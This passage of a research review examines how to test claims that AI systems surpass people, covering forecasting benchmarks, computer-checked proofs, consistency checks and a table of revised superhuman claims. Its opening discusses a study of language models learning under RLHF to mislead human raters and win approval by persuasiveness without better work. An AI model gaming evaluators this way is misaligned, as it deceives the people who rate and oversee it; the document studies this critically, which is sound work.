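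Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined its code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that at least 86% of the questions could not be answered from the text it had. Its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing between two options, and in their rerun it gave the same letter almost every time.

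Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, the full text, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the text was cut short again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, roughly a third of whose problems were affected by the cuts. The lead researcher on the original study told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

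The original result is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. It remains good evidence that evaluators can approve more of a system's work even when the work has not improved, because the human ratings were real whatever caused the model's behaviour. The correction also suggests that this is likely when a model cannot find the right answer, because it can then gain approval only by becoming more persuasive.

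Suppose a system writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, and each rating is the sum of true quality and superficial appeal. If the two are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer will on average be about 1.8 above the mean in both. The answer is better than average, but its rating exceeds the mean by twice as much as its quality does. If all 100 answers are equally good, the whole gain in rating comes from appeal.

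Making work more appealing can also make it worse. As Stiennon and colleagues trained models harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries. Raters could see the faults in this case because the summaries were only a few lines long.

### When preference is sound evidence

Blind preference is good evidence when the work is meant to produce a response in the reader. If most readers find one explanation clearer than another, it is clearer for them, and on matters of taste no further fact could show them wrong. Blind preference is also good evidence when raters can find faults by inspecting the work, provided they have the source material and enough time. In both cases, a fair comparison requires human writers who know the criteria and have a reason to do their best.

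Preference is weak evidence when faults appear only later or where the rater can't see them, as with an untested research idea or a program that fails on rare inputs. In the medical trial in Kenya, for example, reviewers preferred the care given with AI, but patients did no better. Raters may also judge some qualities of the same work more reliably than others. A programmer can tell in ten minutes whether code is readable but may need days to check that it is correct, so asking only which program is better mixes a reliable judgment with an unreliable one.

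Evaluators can again use a sample with known answers to measure their raters' errors. But they need a fresh sample of the system's work after each round of training, because raters who caught the old system's mistakes may miss the new ones. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that had been almost perfect at finding flaws researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It did little better than chance on the mistakes that Wen and colleagues' own models had learned to make.

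## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer in advance?

Some answers can be checked without relying on an answer key or anyone's opinion. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician had found, and evaluators can compare a forecast with what later happens. When neither check is possible, they can still look for answers that contradict each other.

### Proofs that a computer can check

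On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have copied one from its training data.

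In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, before mathematicians had digested its ideas. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound.

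Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them, so using an AI agent to run them does not make the verification circular.

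A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy for one famous conjecture but more work for a large batch, such as the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026. A few days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

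People contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other people had posed the problem and written the mathematics that Claude learned from. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and Claude could do together. It is also little evidence of what imitation alone can achieve, because Claude, like other leading models, learned partly by reinforcement. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a program can reward a correct answer that no teacher knew.

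### From one proof to a general claim

A proof that solves an open problem beats the best answer any person had given, which is the hardest of Cunningham's four comparators to beat. But human mathematicians regularly prove things their teachers could not, without being better than their teachers at everything. A list of open problems also favors the system, because it leaves out every problem that people have solved. Human mathematicians therefore score zero on it, so a system that solves a single problem comes out ahead, while failing to solve one cannot show that the system is worse than people.

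The rate of new solutions is better evidence of general ability. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the systems were not just searching for exceptions.

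METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric. One difficulty is that failed attempts usually go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also notes that developers often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI did disclose that it posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of roughly 9%, but it published its prompts for only ten of them.

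Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the set of problems before testing any models. Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were significant, difficult and still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did in September, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. For two of the five, only one attempt in three succeeded, so a single attempt can easily miss a problem that the model is able to solve.

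These results predate the Riemann proof and the models released since. They also understate how good the models are at mathematics, because only a complete Lean proof counts. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its argument took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

These gaps matter for the claim that a system is better than mathematicians, because that depends on how it does on problems chosen without regard to whether it had solved them. They don't weaken the evidence for the narrower claim that AI has found mathematics nobody knew, since a proof is valid no matter what it cost or how many attempts failed.

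### How to score a forecast

For forecasts, the world eventually supplies the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

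The score rewards people for stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, so it is zero only if the forecaster gives the true chance. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for answering 70%, 0.22 for answering 60%, and 0.30 for answering 100%.

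The formula also shows why it takes so many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead is 0.01, but on a single question the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the expected lead to be twice its standard error. On 64 questions, the standard error would be larger than the expected lead.

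### When the answers leak

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test forecasting systems on questions that have already been settled. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a program built on GPT-4o and called it superhuman. The center based this claim on past questions, comparing the program's forecasts with the pooled forecasts of users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The program searched the web for news before answering. Critics objected that the search could return information from after the supposed date of the forecast, because a page with an old date may contain later edits. The model might also have learned about some of the events in training.

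*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI systems match top forecasters, concludes that nobody had tested this rigorously enough to rule out leakage or chance. It describes a later system that scored 0.108 on two sets of settled questions, compared with a median of 0.111 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. At that rate, a system that reads 20 results per question will encounter at least one leak on 28% of the questions if the leaks are spread evenly.

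Not every leak gives away the answer, but a few that do would make a system look more accurate than it is. If a system with a true score of 0.120 found the answers to a tenth of the questions, it would appear to score 0.108 (lower is better). The developers also tested their system on 64 markets whose outcomes were still unknown, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus.

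### Models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, largely avoids leakage by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, lists scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

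AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equality but don't prove it. The institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

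The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and did not work in teams, although research suggests they do best in teams.

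Copying is also a problem on the platform questions, because systems may see the current market price. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts overall correlated with the prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had done better than the price they were given, and found none that had after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can score well on these questions by repeating a pooled human forecast, much as a near-copy of a labeller scores well against that labeller's answers.

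Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and programs compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still people. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

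Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results are better evidence that they equal the best humans than that they beat them. Forecasting can in principle show whether an AI is better than people, provided that both commit to their answers before the outcome is known and there are enough questions to detect a difference.

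Alexander names conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as one of the remaining challenges. If the condition never occurs, nobody can score the forecast. A forecast about 2100 can be scored only too late to help anyone who needs to decide now whether to trust the system.

### Answers that contradict each other

A system's answers can be shown to be wrong even if nobody knows the right ones. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method. They look for a relation *P* between questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers, and then test whether the answers of a system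 *f* obey it:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, evaluates positions consistently. Without pawns or castling, for example, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

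| Check on Leela | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some would have led to lost games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that let the opponent force checkmate. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold.

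Language models did much worse on forecasts. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both since superseded. They asked for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, which should add up to 100%. They also reworded questions, asked for forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as a world record, and checked conditional probabilities against Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A). They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

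| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantity that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For legal judgments, one test used a model trained to detect human rights violations in court cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" decisions. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects and for altered versions of the same people with better or worse criminal records. It denied bail to 78 of the suspects (5%) but granted it to versions of them with worse records.

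### What a contradiction proves

Each contradiction contains at least one error, so counting contradictions gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose evaluators ask a system 1,000 separate pairs of questions and it contradicts itself on 100 of them. Then at least 100 of its 2,000 answers, or 5%, are wrong. If experts are known to get only 3% of the same questions wrong, the system has not surpassed them.

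Evaluators can measure part of a forecaster's inaccuracy years before anyone learns the outcome by checking whether its probabilities contradict each other. If a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two add up to 120%. Changing them to 60% and 40% would improve its average Brier score on the pair by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. In general, if the two probabilities miss 100% by *v*, the guaranteed improvement is *v*²/4.

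Passing consistency checks is only weak evidence that a system's answers are right. A chess engine that called every position a draw would pass all four of the checks on Leela, and a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would pass the tests for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule. A judge who denied bail to everyone would also be consistent. A system that has learned a misconception from its teachers can apply it consistently, as Goldberg's formulas would have.

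Passing a check is even less informative if the system was trained or prompted to pass it. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on these pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

Contradictions do not necessarily refute a claim of superiority either. Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player, and human players would presumably contradict themselves more often. Comparing the number of contradictions would not settle which side is better, because the side with fewer can still have a higher error rate. Contradictions also establish a minimum error rate only for the cases tested. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures by searching for difficult positions. Such a search is a good way to find faults,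 but it gives little indication of how common they are in ordinary play. Consistency checks can therefore refute a claim that a system is reliable, and sometimes a claim that it is better than people, but they cannot confirm either.

### Settling only the disagreements

Disagreements between a system and experts show where an independent check would be most useful. If both give the same answer to a yes/no question, both are right or both are wrong, so the question cannot affect which of them is more accurate. Evaluators can ignore it and spend their money checking the questions on which the two disagree.

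Suppose a system and a panel of experts each judge whether 10,000 changes to a program introduce a security flaw. They disagree on 600. Settling a case takes a specialist team several days, so the evaluators pick 200 of the 600 at random. The system turns out to be right on 120 and the panel on 80. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The estimated difference in accuracy is

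(600 / 10,000) × (120 − 80) / 200 = 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.0. If the evaluators had instead settled 200 cases chosen from all 10,000, only about 12 would have been disagreements, too few to show a difference this small.

This design also works on a system that has merely learned its teachers' mistakes. The near-copy described earlier outscored a perfect system when marked against a labeller's answers. The near-copy and the labeller disagree on 5% of questions, and the labeller is right on nine out of ten of those. Settling those questions would show that the near-copy is 4 points less accurate than the labeller, because the mistakes they share no longer count in its favour.

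The test measures only the difference in accuracy between the two sides. If the system and the panel both overlooked the same 500 flaws, the test would not reveal them, so the system could win and still be too inaccurate to use. To estimate each side's accuracy, evaluators would also have to determine the right answers for a random sample of the cases where both sides agree. On questions with more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong when they disagree, so the test should count only disagreements where exactly one side is right.

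The method of settling cases must also be independent of both the system and the panel. A third group of experts with the same training might share the panel's blind spots, and specialists who know which answer came from the system might favour one side. Unsettled cases could also change the result. If the specialists could resolve only 150 of the 200 cases, with the system right on 90 and the panel on 60, the panel would be right more often overall if it was right on all the other 50. These may well be the hardest cases, so evaluators shouldn't assume they would split the same way as the others.

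## How often have claims of surpassing humans been revised?

Nobody appears to have counted the claims that AI systems surpass people and checked how many were later revised. Existing lists record when a system first passed a human score. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, for example, sets human performance at zero on every test, so the chart can't show that a human score was too low to begin with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates the crossing for image classification to 2015, based on a claim that a better test later contradicted.

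A list of famous cases cannot show how often claims of surpassing humans are revised, because researchers retest claims that are well known or look doubtful, not a random sample. Suppose developers make 100 claims, other researchers retest ten, and seven fail. If all 100 were retested, the failure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Older claims have also had more time to be retested than recent ones.

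It is still possible to sort the known cases by what happened to them:

- **Upheld:** a stronger test, with better human performers, a more reliable reference standard or new data, gives the same result.
- **Narrowed:** only a smaller claim survives, such as a tie instead of a win, or the developers themselves retreat to one.
- **Overturned:** on the task the claim was about, the system's lead or tie disappears.
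- **Never retested:** no stronger test is known, however much critics have objected to the original.

All four describe the system in the original claim. A later system may do better.

### ImageNet, 2015

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. In its main contest, a system could name five classes for each photograph and was right if one of them matched the label. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images, compared with 5.1% for a human, and called this the first published result to surpass humans on the contest.

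The human error rate came from one annotator, who had practised on 500 images, could see 13 examples of each class while working, and labelled 1,500 test images. With a sample of that size, the rate has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, seven times the system's lead. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

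Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) changed both the answer key and the human labellers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. The original key accepted only one label per image, even when a photograph showed several objects, such as a laptop, a mouse and a screen on a desk. So three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 images and accepted all the correct ones. Five researchers then trained for two months, partly with a 400-page guide to the classes, and labelled 2,000 images, making one guess per image. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four members of the team had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

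| Share of images labelled correctly | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best model tested (2020) | 95.5% | 89.6% |

All five people did better than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points, which overturns the original claim for people who have learned the classes properly. The best person also beat the best model of 2020 on the original images (p = 0.037), and all five beat it on the new images.

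In the retest, the same people wrote the guide, took the test and reviewed the answer key, so an answer that repeated a mistake in the guide could have been marked correct. Three of them had also seen the test images before. Those three waited six months before starting their training, and nobody could see their own answers during the final review. The other two still beat the best model, though one did so only narrowly on the original set. Most of the errors people still made were on images of animals. All five got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

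Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that the labels themselves were poor. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the same images and found that recent models had begun to match the new labels better than the original labels did. This is a fairly direct case of systems surpassing their teachers, since the original labels came from the same labelling effort that produced the training data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images need more than one label.

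New ImageNet labels raised the accuracy of language models that can read images by 5 to 6 points, but the accuracy of models trained to predict ImageNet's classes rose by at most 1.2 points. This could be because the second group had learned some of the old labels' mistakes, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

### Telephone conversations, 2016

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in CallHome people mostly talk to friends and family. The human error rates came from Microsoft's usual transcription process, in which one person types up a recording and a second corrects it.

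A few months later IBM measured the human error rate again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers work separately and a fourth person check the results. They used the best of the three error rates as the standard.

| Share of words wrong | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
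| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

When people transcribed CallHome carefully, they made two-fifths fewer errors and far outperformed both systems. The systems were much closer to people on Switchboard, but most of the speakers in that test also appear in the training recordings, an advantage no transcriber had. These results narrow the claim, since Microsoft's system matched an ordinary professional service but not the best a professional could do.

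### News translation, 2018

Microsoft made a similar claim for translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues had bilingual crowdworkers rate translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The best system and a professional translation scored less than a point apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

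In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same machine and human translations. When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the Chinese, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the machine's version 37% of the time and the human version 52%. They also found the human translations more fluent, both in single sentences and in whole articles.

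The reversal makes sense because some errors can't be detected from a single sentence. If a system translates a company's name in three different ways, each sentence may look fine, but a reader of the whole article will be unsure whether the names refer to the same company. People read news as articles, so the second test is closer to what "news translation" ordinarily means, and its result overturns the claim.

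Toral, Castilho and colleagues also pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were themselves translations from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler and to follow English patterns, which makes them easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did, so using crowdworkers as judges had probably helped the system.

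### Reading and language understanding

The systems' leads were much larger on the leaderboards that Tedeschi and colleagues examined. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers to questions in Wikipedia passages, the best systems led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. On MultiRC, the reading task in SuperGLUE, they led by 7.8.

To calculate the first SQuAD figure, the dataset's creators collected at least three workers' answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt and marked it against the others. A worker who highlighted a slightly different phrase lost the point, even if both phrases answered the question. The instructions also suggested spending 24 seconds on each question. As Tedeschi and colleagues say, this procedure probably underestimates human performance.

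For six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the human score was measured on only 100 questions. On one of these tasks, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%, but the margin of error on the human score is about 6 points. The answer keys also contain mistakes. One MultiRC question asks what affects an object's motion, and its key marks "mass of the object" as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. Being careful would not help a person match that key, but a system may pick up on patterns in how it was written.

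These objections undermine the comparison, but Tedeschi and colleagues did not run a fairer one. They conclude that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. Under the definitions above, the claims count as never retested.

### Reviews that count claims

Medicine comes closest to having a proper count. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for every study up to June 2019 that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images, and found 81 non-randomised ones. The abstracts of 61 described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Of these, 23 described it as superior, and none of the 23 mentioned a need for further prospective trials.

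The evidence behind the abstracts was weak. The typical study compared the AI with four experts, and the reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only six tested the system in a working clinic. Research on treatment policies has a similar limitation, since it relies mostly on past records. Independent checks would have been difficult because only four studies made their data public and only six made their code public.

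Two randomised trials had appeared by then, and only one favoured the software. In that trial, doctors who had software to alert them to polyps during a colonoscopy found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it. In the other, a program for diagnosing cataracts in children was right 87% of the time, while senior consultants were right 99% of the time. The same program had scored 98% in an earlier study that was not randomised. Two trials are far too few to estimate how often such claims are revised, but the second shows that a program can be much less accurate in a clinic than in earlier tests.

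Reviews of radiology software have measured this shrinkage more widely. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 83 studies that tested algorithms on images from outside their development data. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on the outside images, and 24% did substantially worse. A separate review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. In 60 of the studies, the drop was 10% or less.

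These figures mean that a narrow lead over radiologists, measured at the developers' own hospital, is weak evidence of a lead anywhere else. They are not counts of overturned claims, because an algorithm that led by a wide margin could lose 6% and still be ahead, and radiologists might also do worse on images from an unfamiliar hospital. Yu and colleagues note that the outside datasets were usually smaller and that unflattering results may have gone unpublished.

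More recent reviews still have mixed results. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies in which AI and clinicians judged the same patients. The AI caught 88% of cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the clinicians, who caught 77%, but the studies had not formally tested the difference patient by patient. *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* covers studies published up to August 2025 and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

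An AI system can be called superior even when it does worse than humans on one measure. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, five of which compared AI directly with specialists. It lists a comparison by Cao and colleagues as "AI superior". In that comparison, the AI caught 70 of 76 cases and local radiologists caught 25, but the AI also raised 198 false alarms, compared with 25 for the radiologists. Whether 45 more cases are worth 173 more false alarms depends on the disease and on what happens to a patient after an alarm.

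Outside medicine, many studies give too little information for readers to judge whether a system has surpassed humans. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review of existing human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples of easily recruited people, and different test items for people and models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people rated a system's writing often left out basic details of the rating procedure, which others would need to repeat the human half of the comparison.

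### The cases side by side

The table sorts the main claims discussed so far by outcome. Several are claims to have matched people, not surpassed them.

| Claim | Year | Comparator | Reference standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats top Go players | 2016 | Champions | Game results | Upheld: a later version beat the top-ranked player |
| AI forecasters match the best people | 2026 | Superforecasters | Later events | Upheld: professionals and programs also tied in a live contest |
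| Claude and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | All earlier attempts | Computer-checked proof | Upheld by independent checkers |
| Formulas beat the psychologists they copy | 1970 | Each formula's own teacher | Recorded diagnoses | Narrowed: no clear gain over experts |
| Microsoft's system transcribes calls as well as people | 2016 | A professional service | Reference transcripts | Narrowed: careful transcribers did better |
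| AlphaStar beats StarCraft professionals | 2018 | Two professionals | Game results | Narrowed: better than 99.8% of players under tighter limits |
| Offline learning beats its demonstrators | by 2021 | Average return in the data | Simulated returns | Narrowed: many methods did not clearly beat a noise-free controller |
| KataGo is stronger than any professional | by 2022 | Professionals | Game results | Narrowed: true on average, but it loses to trained attackers |
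| Strong models surpass weak teachers | 2023 | A smaller model | Known answers | Narrowed: some were already far ahead before the training |
| AMIE beats primary care doctors | 2024 | Doctors typing in a chat | Ratings of consultations with actors | Narrowed: tied with clinicians on real patients |
| o1-preview is superhuman at diagnosis | 2024 | Doctors, many from earlier studies | Marking schemes and final diagnoses | Narrowed: "superhuman" left the title |
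| A network beats people on ImageNet | 2015 | One annotator | One label per image | Overturned |
| Microsoft's system translates news as well as people | 2018 | A professional translation | Crowdworkers' ratings of sentences | Overturned for whole articles |
| AI research ideas are more novel | 2024 | Experts' ideas | Blind reviews | Overturned: the lead vanished once researchers tried the ideas |
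| CheXNet beats radiologists at finding pneumonia | 2017 | Average of four radiologists | The same radiologists' labels | Never retested |
| The AI Clinician doses better than doctors | 2018 | Average doctor | Estimates from past records | Never retested on patients' survival |
| Google's system reads mammograms better | 2020 | The original readers | Biopsies and follow-up | Never retested alone: MASAI tested radiologists using AI |
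| Trained models write better summaries | 2020 | People who wrote the posts | Raters' preferences | Never retested |
| Models beat the average labeller on SST-2 and SNLI | 2021 | Average labeller | Majority vote, plus assumptions | Never retested |
| Systems beat people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD | by 2023 | Mostly crowdworkers | Mostly crowdworkers' labels | Never retested |
| Chess models outplay their teachers | 2024 | Best-rated player in the data | Games against an engine | Never retested |
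| A GPT-4o forecaster is superhuman | 2024 | Pooled Metaculus forecasts | Events already settled | Never retested without possible leaks |
| MAI-DxO out-diagnoses doctors | 2025 | 21 generalists without references | Published diagnoses | Never retested |
| A model identifies bloggers' gender better than people | 2025 | Five annotators | Bloggers' own reports | Never retested |
| A model predicts research results better than experts | 2025 | Vote of five experts | Benchmark results | Never retested |

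Of these 25 claims, 11 have never been put to a stronger test. The other 14 were either tested further or scaled back by their authors. Three of them held up, eight were narrowed and three were overturned. For the reasons given at the start, 11 out of 14 is not a reliable estimate of how often such claims are revised.

### What the revised claims had in common

The three overturned claims rested on human labels, ratings and reviews, while the three upheld claims rested on games, events and a proof, which no judge's opinion could change. The claims about KataGo and AlphaStar also rested on objective results but were still challenged. Nobody disputed who had won the games, only whether the opponents and playing conditions had been a fair test.

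A weak human baseline is the most common fault. The human standard was one annotator on ImageNet and an ordinary transcription service for telephone calls, and people scored higher when researchers measured their performance more carefully. This is unsurprising, since developers may tune a system to a test for years, while the people often see only a few examples and work to a deadline. The claimed leads on ImageNet, in speech and in translation were also under one point, so a small improvement in the human score was enough to remove them.

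ImageNet and SQuAD used a single reference answer per item, so people lost marks for correct answers that differed from it. The other recurring problem is that systems were tested on familiar material. On new images, the best ImageNet model lost about 6 points, while each of the five people lost less than one. Systems got similar help from Switchboard speakers who appeared in both the training and test data, and from "Chinese" test sentences that were themselves translations.

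This does not prove that such faults make a claim more likely to be false, because they also make it more likely that someone will retest it. CheXNet has nearly all of them: a small panel, no independent answer key and a lead that did not hold against one of the four radiologists. It was never retested, and neither were some claims with much stronger evidence.

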